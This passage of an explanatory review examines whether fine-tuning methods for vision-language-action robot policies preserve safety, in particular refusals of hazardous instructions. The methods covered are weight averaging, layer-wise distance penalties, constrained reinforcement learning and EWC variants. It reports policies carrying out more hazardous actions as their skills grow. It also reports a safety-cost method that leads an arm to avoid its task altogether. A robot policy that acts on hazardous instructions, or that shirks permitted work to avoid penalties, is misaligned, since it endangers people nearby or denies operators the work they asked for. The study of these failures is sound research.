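On the mug task, the language model's coefficient mattered most, and its best value was about 0.8. The best value for the vision encoder and the action expert was 1, which means using the fine-tuned weights unchanged. Across all three LIBERO tasks, averaging only the language model's weights worked about as well as averaging all the weights.

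This shortcut saves little and could harm safety. If part of a refusal depends on the action expert, averaging only the language model leaves that part as it was after fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues chose the coefficients by success on permitted tasks, which never require refusal, so this criterion does not favor coefficients that preserve it.

Integrators often add several tasks over time. Yadav and colleagues tested this on the physical robot. They taught it the plate task, averaged the weights with $a = 0.5$, then fine-tuned the result on the whiteboard task and averaged again. The final policy did better on both tasks than a policy co-fine-tuned twice.

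Repeated averaging does not keep returning the policy to the original base, however. Each round starts from the previous merged policy, so if the $n$th round of fine-tuning changes the weights by $d_n$, then

$$\tilde\theta_n = \tilde\theta_{n-1} + a\,d_n = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n)$$

With $a = 0.5$, each round adds half of its own weight change to the changes kept from earlier rounds. Two rounds that push the weights equally far in the same direction therefore move the merged policy as far from the base as one round without averaging. A refusal that survives the first new task could still disappear by the fifth, so an integrator would have to test it again after each task.

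### MAPS: different limits for different modules

RETAIN protects what a robot policy has already learned. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea one stage earlier, when a vision-language model first learns to control a robot. That model has no robot skills to preserve, so *MAPS* measures whether staying close to it helps the new policy handle unfamiliar objects and scenes.

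They first froze different parts of the model. Their policies have two image encoders: DINOv2, which captures shape and depth, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text. In SimplerEnv, freezing DINOv2 raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 8.9% to 33.6%. Freezing the whole language model reduced success on the training tasks from 13.5% to zero. Applying the same distance penalty to every part of the model gave 26.5% on the training tasks but only 13.6% on unfamiliar ones.

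MAPS therefore makes the penalty strongest in the early visual layers and weakens it in equal steps towards the language layers:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)$$

where $k$ is a layer's position and $K$ is the number of positions. With four positions and $\lambda_{\max} = 0.6$, the strengths would be 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. New parts such as the action head have no earlier weights to stay close to, so MAPS trains them without a penalty.

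The penalty does not act at every step. Let $\theta_0$ be the vision-language model's weights, $g_t$ the gradient of the task loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), and $\tilde\theta_t$ the weights after an ordinary update. MAPS first computes

$$c_t = -\,g_t^{\top}(\theta_{t-1} - \theta_0)$$

If $c_t$ is negative, it pulls the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \lambda_k\, r_t\,(\tilde\theta_t - \theta_0), \qquad r_t = \frac{\max(0,\; \gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1})}{\gamma_t}$$

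Here $\gamma_t$ is the distance between $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta_0$, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the distance before the update. If an update increases the distance from 2 to 2.5, then $r_t = 0.2$. With $\lambda_k = 0.5$, MAPS removes a tenth of the total change, which leaves a distance of 2.25. With $\lambda_k = 1$, the distance returns to 2.

A negative $c_t$ means that a small move back towards $\theta_0$ would lower the task loss, and MAPS restrains a layer only in this case. If the demonstrations steadily push a layer away from its starting point, MAPS does not restrain it, regardless of what else that layer was doing.

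The table compares MAPS with ordinary training. The MiniVLA policies use a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters. For LIBERO, Huang and colleagues trained on 90 tasks and used four other groups as the unfamiliar tasks.

| Policy and test | Training tasks, ordinary | Training tasks, MAPS | Unfamiliar tasks, ordinary | Unfamiliar tasks, MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-VQ, SimplerEnv | 44.0% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 34.4% |
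| MiniVLA-OFT, SimplerEnv | 13.5% | 30.0% | 8.9% | 35.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, SimplerEnv | 23.0% | 23.0% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| MiniVLA-VQ, LIBERO | 79.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 4.75% |
| MiniVLA-OFT, LIBERO | 91.0% | 91.0% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| VLA-Adapter, LIBERO | 83.0% | 88.0% | 2.5% | 4.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO | 92.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| MiniVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 40.0% | 72.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% |

MAPS caused little or no loss in performance on the training tasks, but all the large gains were with MiniVLA-OFT. On CALVIN, a simulated test with chains of five instructions, MAPS raised the average number of instructions completed per chain by 0.7 for MiniVLA-OFT and 0.1 for OpenVLA-OFT. Success on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks stayed at or below 7% for every policy. The Franka averages come from 40 trials each, after training on 150 demonstrations per task. The number of demonstrations is from Huang and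 colleagues' slides for the CVPR 2026 conference.

Freezing the right part of the model worked nearly as well as MAPS. On SimplerEnv, MiniVLA-OFT with DINOv2 frozen scored 30.5% on the training tasks and 33.6% on unfamiliar ones. On LIBERO, VLA-Adapter with its early language layers frozen scored 91% on the training tasks and 4.5% on unfamiliar ones. But freezing those layers on SimplerEnv reduced success on the training tasks to zero. The main practical advantage of MAPS may be that an integrator doesn't have to guess which part to freeze.

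An integrator would still have to choose $\lambda_{\max}$, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 across the experiments. For VLA-Adapter, Huang and colleagues compared several strengths and schedules on the same LIBERO tasks used for the final result, so the reported gain there is probably somewhat overstated. In that comparison, a strong uniform penalty, with a strength of 3 in every layer, gave 51% success on the training tasks, compared with 88% under the best MAPS setting.

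RETAIN and MAPS seem to conflict on how to treat the language model. RETAIN gets most of its benefit from pulling the language model back toward its base weights, while MAPS leaves the model's last layers unrestrained. This is probably because RETAIN starts from a released robot policy, whose language model can already guide an arm, while MAPS starts from an ordinary vision-language model, which has to learn to do so. The MAPS schedule looks less suitable for preserving refusals, because it gives the least protection to the layers that combine visual features with the instruction.

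### Restoring language to a finished policy

Developers can also average a policy's weights with those of the vision-language model from which they built the base policy. Aissi and colleagues tried this with two finished policies, π0-FAST and π0.5, both built from PaliGemma. They measured retained knowledge with image captioning and questions about images, and measured task success in simulation.

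Averaging π0-FAST with PaliGemma using a single coefficient worked badly. The robot never completed a task when π0-FAST made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the average. The two models' weights are probably too far apart. RETAIN averages a policy with a briefly fine-tuned version of itself, whereas π0-FAST started from PaliGemma and was then trained on a very large number of recordings.

Their method divides the change that robot training made to each weight matrix into separate components, by a standard technique called singular value decomposition, and gives every component its own coefficient:

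$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_{k} a_k\,\sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ is PaliGemma's weight matrix. Each product $u_k v_k^{\top}$ is one direction of change, and $\sigma_k$ is its size. Setting every $a_k$ to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting every $a_k$ to 1 gives the robot policy.

Aissi and colleagues trained the coefficients on 5,000 examples of the robot policy's own actions and 5,000 of PaliGemma's captions. They also added penalties on output differences, which kept the merged model's text close to PaliGemma's and its actions close to the robot policy's. Training the approximately 380,000 coefficients took roughly three hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

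The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about images. It also shows the average success rate over three groups of LIBERO tasks and three tasks in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator.

| Model | Image questions | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| π0-FAST, restored | 28.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% | 51.3% |
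| π0.5, restored | 48.7% | 90.2% | 45.0% |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, uniform average with 90% π0-FAST | 9.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

For π0.5, the method recovered most of the lost question answering while barely lowering scores on LIBERO and lowering them by about six points on RoboCasa. For π0-FAST, it recovered less, and scores fell by about nine points on LIBERO and 13 on RoboCasa. Aissi and colleagues suggest that π0-FAST did worse because it produces words and actions through the same output layer. They did not test the method on a physical robot, and they trained the coefficients on examples from LIBERO.

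Much of the merged model's performance depended on the output-difference penalties. Removing the penalty for differing from PaliGemma lowered a caption-quality score for π0.5 from 29.5 to 7.9, and removing the penalty for differing from the robot policy's actions lowered task success from 93.3% to 71.5%. These are the most direct robot results on output-difference penalties, although they come from training the coefficients used to average weights, not from fine-tuning a policy on a new task.

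Restoring the model's language ability would not necessarily make the robot safer. The examples used to train the coefficients reward the merged model for moving as the finished policy did. If that policy carried out hazardous instructions, this objective would not teach the merged model to stop doing so, even if it could name the hazard when asked, as GPT-6 Astra could in Grover's experiment.

The method could also remove a disposition that the policy acquired during robot training. For π0.5, the learned coefficients reset the 200 largest components of each weight change to their PaliGemma values and kept more of the smaller ones. The policy still succeeded on LIBERO. If a developer had trained π0.5 to refuse and the refusal depended on some of those large components, restoring the policy's language ability would erase the refusal, and neither the captions nor the LIBERO tasks would reveal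 the loss.

### Whether staying close preserves a refusal

Nobody seems to have tried weight averaging or a distance penalty on a base policy known to refuse. The claim that these methods preserve safety is extrapolated from results on skills. It is plausible, because a policy that stays close to its starting point should change less in every respect, including ones the integrator never thought to test.

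But averaging can restore only what the base policy had. If the base policy carries out hazardous instructions whenever it can, mixing it back in adds no restraint. It may even increase the danger, because RETAIN makes a new skill work in more scenes, and in HazardArena the policies carried out more hazards as their skills improved. A robot that learned to put plates in a rack in one kitchen and can now do it in others may also be better at putting the wrong object in the wrong place in those kitchens.

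When the base policy does refuse, $a$ determines how much of the refusal remains. Take the simple action head from the discussion of freezing, with speed $w\,m + v\,z$, where $m = 1$ signals a call to move and $z = 1$ a hazard. The weights $w$ and $v$ are the two averaged earlier, with $w = 1$ and $v = -1$ in the base policy and $w = 2$ and $v = -0.5$ after fine-tuning. The merged policy then moves at speed $1 + a$ in a safe scene and $1.5a$ in a hazardous one, so it stops completely for the hazard only at $a = 0$, which is the unchanged base policy. If the new task needs a speed of at least 1.8, the integrator has to choose $a = 0.8$ or more, and the arm approaches the hazard at a speed of 1.2 or more.

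A real network might do better, with its refusal remaining intact up to some value of $a$ and then disappearing abruptly. But if the refusal disappeared at 0.6 and task success peaked at 0.8, RETAIN's procedure would select 0.8, because the validation scene contains only a permitted task. All the coefficients Yadav and colleagues chose in LIBERO were 0.7 or higher.

Distance penalties have the same weakness, because an integrator who tunes their strength for task success may weaken them until the policy loses a refusal. An output-difference penalty could protect refusals more directly if the integrator also computed it on hazardous instructions. Cross-instruction anchoring could protect them in a similar way.

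In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tune language models with an output-difference penalty that gets stronger when the training data look risky. After training on harmful examples, harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 96% under ordinary fine-tuning. An integrator's demonstrations of permitted tasks would probably all look harmless, so this kind of penalty might stay at its weakest even as the policy's refusals weakened.

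Averaging makes the necessary test convenient, because one training run yields a candidate policy for every value of $a$. An integrator could test each candidate on paired scenes like those in HazardArena, discard any whose commit rate in the hazardous scenes is higher than the base policy's, and choose among the rest by task success. With nine values of $a$ and 50 trials in each kind of scene, this would take 900 trials for one pair of scenes. If every candidate that can do the new task has also stopped refusing, averaging alone cannot solve the problem, and the integrator would need to add refusals to the training data.

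## Fine-tuning under a safety cost: SafeVLA and safe continual learning

Keeping a fine-tuned policy close to its base policy can't add caution that the base policy lacks. Training under a safety cost counts harmful events during practice and adjusts the policy when there are too many. The experiments on VLA policies measured task success and safety behaviour, mainly collision avoidance. The policies learned that behaviour during training, but the experiments did not test whether it survived later fine-tuning. Research on safe continual learning has studied robots through a series of changes, but it has used small simulated controllers and measured only the forgetting of skills.

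### A limit on expected cost

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries only to raise the reward. The constrained version also counts costs, such as 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle, and sets a limit $d$ on them:

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le d, \qquad J_r=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\quad J_c=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A common way to solve the problem is to charge the policy a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit:

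$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\theta\;\; J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big), \qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\hat{J}_c-d)\big)$$

The second formula updates the weight on the safety cost after each round of training, where $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost measured in that round and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

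Suppose a robot can carry a cup along two routes. The short route has an average reward of 0.9 and an average cost of 0.5, because it passes close to a vase. The long route has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1. The cost limit is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05, as in *SafeDojo* (2026). If a route's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, the short route scores higher at $\lambda=0$. The two tie at $\lambda=0.25$. At $\lambda=0.3$ the short route scores $0.9-0.3\times0.5=0.75$ and the long route scores $0.8-0.3\times0.1=0.77$.

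If $\lambda$ starts at zero, each round on the short route raises it by $0.05\times(0.5-0.2)=0.015$, so the robot switches to the long route after 17 rounds. Each round on the long route then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.005 until the robot switches back. Over time the robot takes the short route past the vase in about a quarter of rounds, so its average cost is $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1=0.2$, exactly the limit. A limit on expected cost restricts how often harm happens on average, but it does not rule out any particular accident.

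The simpler alternative is a fixed penalty, like the one for collisions in VLA-Stem's separately trained module. It avoids the back-and-forth, but the developer has to guess the right size for the penalty in advance. With either approach, the policy can learn how heavily collisions are penalized only by causing some, so training usually takes place in a simulator.

### SafeVLA: hazards in simulated homes

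*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applied the multiplier method to a mobile robot with an arm. It started from SPOC, a policy that had learned by imitation in simulation. The robot had to find an object in a home with several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in a task called Fetch. The scenes came from a collection of 150,000 generated interiors.

Zhang and colleagues made sure these scenes contained five kinds of hazard: narrow corners where the robot gets stuck, obstacles it has seen that are now out of view, fragile items standing close together, objects balanced near an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. For the finding task, they set the limit at about 2.3 per trial, which is 20% of the cost that an existing method, FLaRe, had settled at.

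FLaRe trains with the same kind of reinforcement learning but rewards only task success. The table also includes a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations. Costs are averages per trial.

| Policy | Finding: success | Finding: cost | Picking up: success | Picking up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
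| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. Its average success rate was about three percentage points higher, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 3.85%, so limiting the cost did not lower task success here. In a separate comparison, the adjustable multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

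On Fetch, FLaRe's success rate was more than four times SPOC's, and its safety cost was three times as high. This resembles the pattern in HazardArena, where hazards grew with skill. A robot that gets further into a task has more chances to knock something over, and a reward for success alone does not penalize it for doing so.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the policies unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. SafeVLA's average safety cost in these trials was 2.2, compared with 14.6 for SPOC and 71.7 for FLaRe. This suggests that SafeVLA's caution did not depend on the robot following a familiar path to its goal. The evidence would be more convincing with a measure of how much each robot moved, because a robot that stops early has fewer chances to hit things.

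The policy's caution depended on what the training scenes contained. When Zhang and colleagues trained in single rooms without the hazards, the safety cost of the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Success probably fell partly because the policy had no practice moving between rooms. Changing the colours in the test scenes also raised the safety cost of Fetch from less than 9 to 15.3.

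SPOC had no safety training, so these results show that a safety cost can create a disposition to avoid physical hazards, but not that it can preserve one. The instructions were also harmless. A safety cost might teach a policy to decline a dangerous instruction if an event such as a HazardArena commit increased that cost, because staying still would then be the response with the lowest cost, but SafeVLA did not test this.

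### ShieldVLA: switching between reward and safety

A multiplier applies one price everywhere, including in the middle of an empty room. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that this makes a policy needlessly timid in some places while still allowing violations in others. Their method trains a second network, a safety critic, to judge whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. If so, training considers only the task reward. If not, it ignores the reward and moves the action in whichever direction the critic rates as safer:

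$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta)+\beta\,(1-\zeta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta)\big]$$

The switch $\zeta$ is 1 when the critic rates the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The factor $\beta$ rises and falls with the measured cost, like a Lagrange multiplier, but it acts only in states the critic has flagged.

The critic learns from a safety margin $\ell$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For an observation $o$ followed by $o'$ and the next action $a'$, its training target is

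$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\,\min\big\{\ell(o),\;Q(o',a')\big\}$$

where $Q$ is the critic's own estimate for the next step. Suppose the robot is comfortably clear of a table, with a margin of 0.5, but is moving so fast that the estimate for the next step is −0.2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target is $0.05-0.18=-0.13$. The critic learns to flag the state before anything has gone wrong. An ordinary cost would still be zero at that moment.

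Tayal and Nambi obtain the margin from camera images by using a general vision-language model to score each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They calibrate the scores with one label per trial, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The robot does not need the vision-language model after training.

They compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, with 200 test trials in each. They counted a trial as a success only if it finished without any violation, so their success rates are not comparable with those Zhang and colleagues report.

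| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| SafeVLA's homes, finding | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| SafeVLA's homes, Fetch | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

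Tayal and Nambi claim a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's and a safety cost 57% lower on average. The success figure matches the table, but the cost figure looks slightly too high, because the five reductions average about 47% and the total cost over all environments falls by 55%. The reduction was smallest, at 21%, on the finding task SafeVLA was designed for.

The switch itself seems to help success more than safety. On the small wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state. Success fell from 54% to 33%, while the safety cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. Replacing the image scores with a simpler collision signal cut the cost on that robot to 2.8, but success fell to 31%. An integrator who mainly wants to avoid contact might prefer the simpler signal.

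Training ShieldVLA with three random seeds gave consistent results in every environment, but 32% to 68% of trials failed or involved a violation, depending on the environment. ShieldVLA has not yet been tested on physical robots. The policies again started without safety training.

### SafeDojo: practising in predicted video

*SafeDojo* reduces the need for a simulator by training the policy inside a video model's predictions of what the camera would see after each chunk of actions. One small network estimates whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. The policy tries 16 action sequences from each starting scene, and training favours those that score well relative to the others after subtracting $\lambda$ times their relative cost.

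Learning to recognise contact still requires examples of it. For each group of tasks, the video model and the two judges trained on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. To adapt the system to a real arm, the experimenters recorded only collision-free demonstrations, 50 per task.

All the methods compared started from the same variant of OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. The tests used LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. Level I puts the obstacle near the target object, as in training, and Level II puts it in an unfamiliar position along the robot's path. WoVR is another method that trains the policy in predicted video, but it has no safety cost. The collision column averages the published results for individual tasks.

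| Method | Level I: task success | Level I: success without collision | Level I: trials without collision | Level II: success without collision | Franka arm: task success | Franka arm: success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 20% | 10% |
| With AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 40% | 36% |
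| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 44.0% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 76% | 70% |

OpenVLA-OFT (first row) was trained on collision-free demonstrations, but a quarter of the Level I tasks it completed still involved a collision. SafeVLA and SafeDojo reduced collisions by similar, modest amounts, so SafeDojo's lead of about eight points in safe success came mostly from completing more tasks. The AEGIS filter prevented more collisions than either but sharply lowered task success, whereas it had raised task success in Hu and colleagues' own tests. The results may differ because some policies recover better than others from the filter's corrections.

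SafeDojo's advantage was much larger in the physical tests, which covered five tasks with ten trials each and placed a box in the robot's path. SafeDojo completed the task without touching the box in 35 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for SafeVLA. WoVR completed the task in 33 trials but hit the box in 22 of them, so its success rate alone would have made it look like a good choice.

The multiplier's starting value also needed tuning, even though the multiplier adjusts automatically during training. On one task, starting $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. Training used only 20 to 100 updates, and each update changes $\lambda$ by 0.005 when the cost is 0.1 away from the limit. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed lowered safe success by only two points on the same task. SafeVLA's advantage over fixed penalties may therefore not carry over to short fine-tuning runs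 like these.

### Elastic weight consolidation and its safety variants

Integrators rarely use a policy for only one task, so a policy that has learned to respect a safety limit must keep respecting it as its tasks change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods from safe and continual learning can achieve this, alone or together.

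Their starting point for retention is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which scales the distance penalty by each weight's importance to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\big[g_i^2\big],\quad g_i=\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of weights at the end of the old task, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative $g_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the probability of an action $a$ in a state $s$, and the importance $F_i$ is the average of $g_i^2$ over the states the old policy visited and the actions it took. With $\kappa=10$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 5 to the loss if its importance is 4, but 0.0125 if its importance is 0.01.

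EWC protects whatever the old policy did, safe or unsafe. Coursey and colleagues tried two changes. Safe EWC keeps the penalty on weight changes and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and changes how each weight's importance is calculated, dividing each sample's contribution by $c+1$, where $c$ is the safety cost at that moment. This makes the penalty for changing weights smaller for those that matter to high-cost behaviour than for those that matter to safe behaviour.

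The three test robots were simulated. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant, a four-legged one, received a reward for running fast and a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. After each million steps, both robots lost their front or back legs or got them back, so they had to learn to move again under the same speed limit. The third robot, an arm, learned to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. A coffee mug stood in its way, and the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

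Forgetting is the reward lost between leaving a condition and returning to it, divided by the total reward gained in learning. If the reward rose from 0 to 2,000 during learning and was 1,500 when the robot returned, forgetting would be 0.25. For the arm, forgetting is calculated from success instead of reward. Total cost is the number of violations during training, averaged over visits to each condition, so it measures how safely the robot learned, not how safe the finished policy was.

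The tables compare these methods with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and three methods that limit cost. PPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and CPPO-PID adjusts that multiplier with a feedback controller. CPO instead restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: forgetting | HalfCheetah: cost | Ant: reward | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost |
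|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

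| Method | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

With EWC, which protects weights, the runners broke the speed limit about as often as under plain PPO, and HalfCheetah forgot just as much. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier study by members of the same group, also found that EWC did not keep the robot within the limit, and that a stronger EWC penalty did not necessarily reduce forgetting.

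Coursey and colleagues conclude that methods built for safety tend to forget more. CPO's results support this on all three robots, but those of the Lagrange multiplier methods do not. On HalfCheetah and Ant, CPPO-PID forgot no more than plain PPO. PPO-Lag forgot only slightly more than PPO on HalfCheetah, and less on Ant. SafeVLA belongs to the same family as PPO-Lag, so CPO's heavy forgetting is a poor guide to how much SafeVLA would forget.

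Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both runners, with a reward close to that of the cost-limited methods. The published breakdown has no run that subtracts the cost from the reward without also using EWC, so it is unclear how much EWC contributed. Subtracting the cost may account for nearly all of the safety gain.

On the arm, the same method mostly stopped the robot from doing its task. A mug lying flat has a cost of 90, which Safe EWC turns into a penalty of 450 at every step. A policy can avoid that penalty by staying away from the mug, which means not attempting the task. Low forgetting is also not an achievement when the policy has little skill to lose. Moderate differences in cost between methods mean little because costs on the arm varied so much. For plain PPO, the standard deviation was more than twice the average.

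Safe EWC also depends on where the cost enters the calculation. Coursey and colleagues tried adding it to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The HalfCheetah results matched those of EWC without a safety cost in every published digit. Unless this is a copying error, it is probably because a measured cost added to the loss is a constant, which has no gradient and so doesn't affect how the weights are updated.

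### Why protecting the right weights was not enough

Cost-Fisher EWC fails because it makes the weights behind unsafe behaviour easier to change without adding a training signal that favours safer behaviour. The reward is still higher for running faster, so training adjusts those weights to increase speed, and the robot breaks the limit again.

The method also had little safe behaviour to protect. It measures each weight's importance on the final episode of a task, when the runner has learned to go as fast as it can. The steps below the speed limit may be only those where it was still accelerating or had stumbled, and protecting the weights that produced them would not preserve a tendency to stay under the limit.

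The weighting is also mild on the runners, where a step above the limit has a cost of 1 and so still counts half as much as a safe step. But mild weighting can't be the whole explanation, because on the arm a flat mug reduces a sample's weight to 1/91, and the cost was still close to that of ordinary EWC.

Weight protection could still work for a policy that already declines unsafe actions. If a base policy reliably declined to put a fork in a power outlet, an integrator could measure each weight's importance in similar scenes and protect the weights behind the refusal. Measuring importance only on permitted tasks could give those weights low scores and leave them free to change. For future work, Coursey and colleagues propose a related combination of EWC, to preserve what matters for safety, and replay, to rehearse dangerous states.

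The task changes are the closest Coursey and colleagues come to measuring the forgetting of safety itself. Under CPO, the cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, and again when it came to the button a second time, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They interpret this as the policy forgetting the constraint. The arm may also have been passing the mug in a new movement it had not yet mastered, though that explains the second jump less well. Safe EWC avoided the jumps, but its success rate was low, so the arm may rarely have come near the mug.

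These policies are only indirect evidence about VLA policies because they learned from scratch, took positions and joint angles as input instead of camera images, and received no written instructions. Losing two legs is also a far bigger change for a robot than a new kitchen task. A pretrained policy might keep its safe behaviour better because it needs to change less. But it might also become unsafe in ways that checking a speed limit would miss, such as no longer recognising an object as dangerous. EWC's penalty on changing important weights also barely reduced forgetting in π0 and GR00T N1.5, at least for skills, so there is little reason to expect EWC alone to work better on larger policies.

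### Adapting on a real robot

A policy may need to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, where mistakes are safest. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, point out that resetting a physical robot is expensive and that many of its mistakes can't be undone. Josifovski and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation*, address this by combining safe reinforcement learning with continual learning, so that a policy trained in varied simulations can adjust to a real robot. They report that the policy adapted while limiting safety risks and without losing the general skill it had learned in simulation. It was a reinforcement-learning controller, not a VLA policy, so the result supports combining the two methods on hardware but isn't evidence about refusing instructions.

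### Forgetting under on-policy reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may reduce forgetting even without a safety cost. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy learns from actions it has just proposed, whereas imitation learning trains it to copy actions it might never have chosen. Research on language models suggests that training a model on its own outputs disrupts its earlier abilities less.

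*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) applies this idea to VLA policies that learn one task after another. For each image and instruction, the policy proposes several action chunks. Training scores them by how closely they match a human demonstration and makes the better ones more likely, without running a robot or a simulator. On LIBERO, the paper reports a 22% gain in average success over ordinary fine-tuning when tasks arrive in sequence, and adaptation to new tasks with only 20% of the training data.

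In that work, forgetting means losing skills. The score rewards resemblance to the demonstration and has no term for harm, so if every demonstration shows a permitted task, keeping a refusal does not raise a policy's score. Training a policy on its own actions does not make it safe either. FLaRe also used reinforcement learning, and on Fetch it collided with far more objects than the policy trained only by imitation.

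## What an integrator needs to apply each recipe

Training under a safety cost requires somewhere the robot can make mistakes, usually a simulator. Other recipes require the base policy's original training data, a second copy of its weights, or demonstrations of refusing. Many integrators have only a released policy, one graphics processor (GPU) and a few dozen recordings of their task. The official guides assume roughly these resources, and they measure success at the new task but not whether the policy keeps its safety behaviour.

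### What the open policies train by default

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0 and π0.5, publishes its training code as *openpi*, which supports both LoRA and full fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the released π0.5 leaves out the parts of the research version that predict subtasks or turn actions into tokens. An integrator who wants knowledge insulation would therefore have to add the training loss on action tokens.

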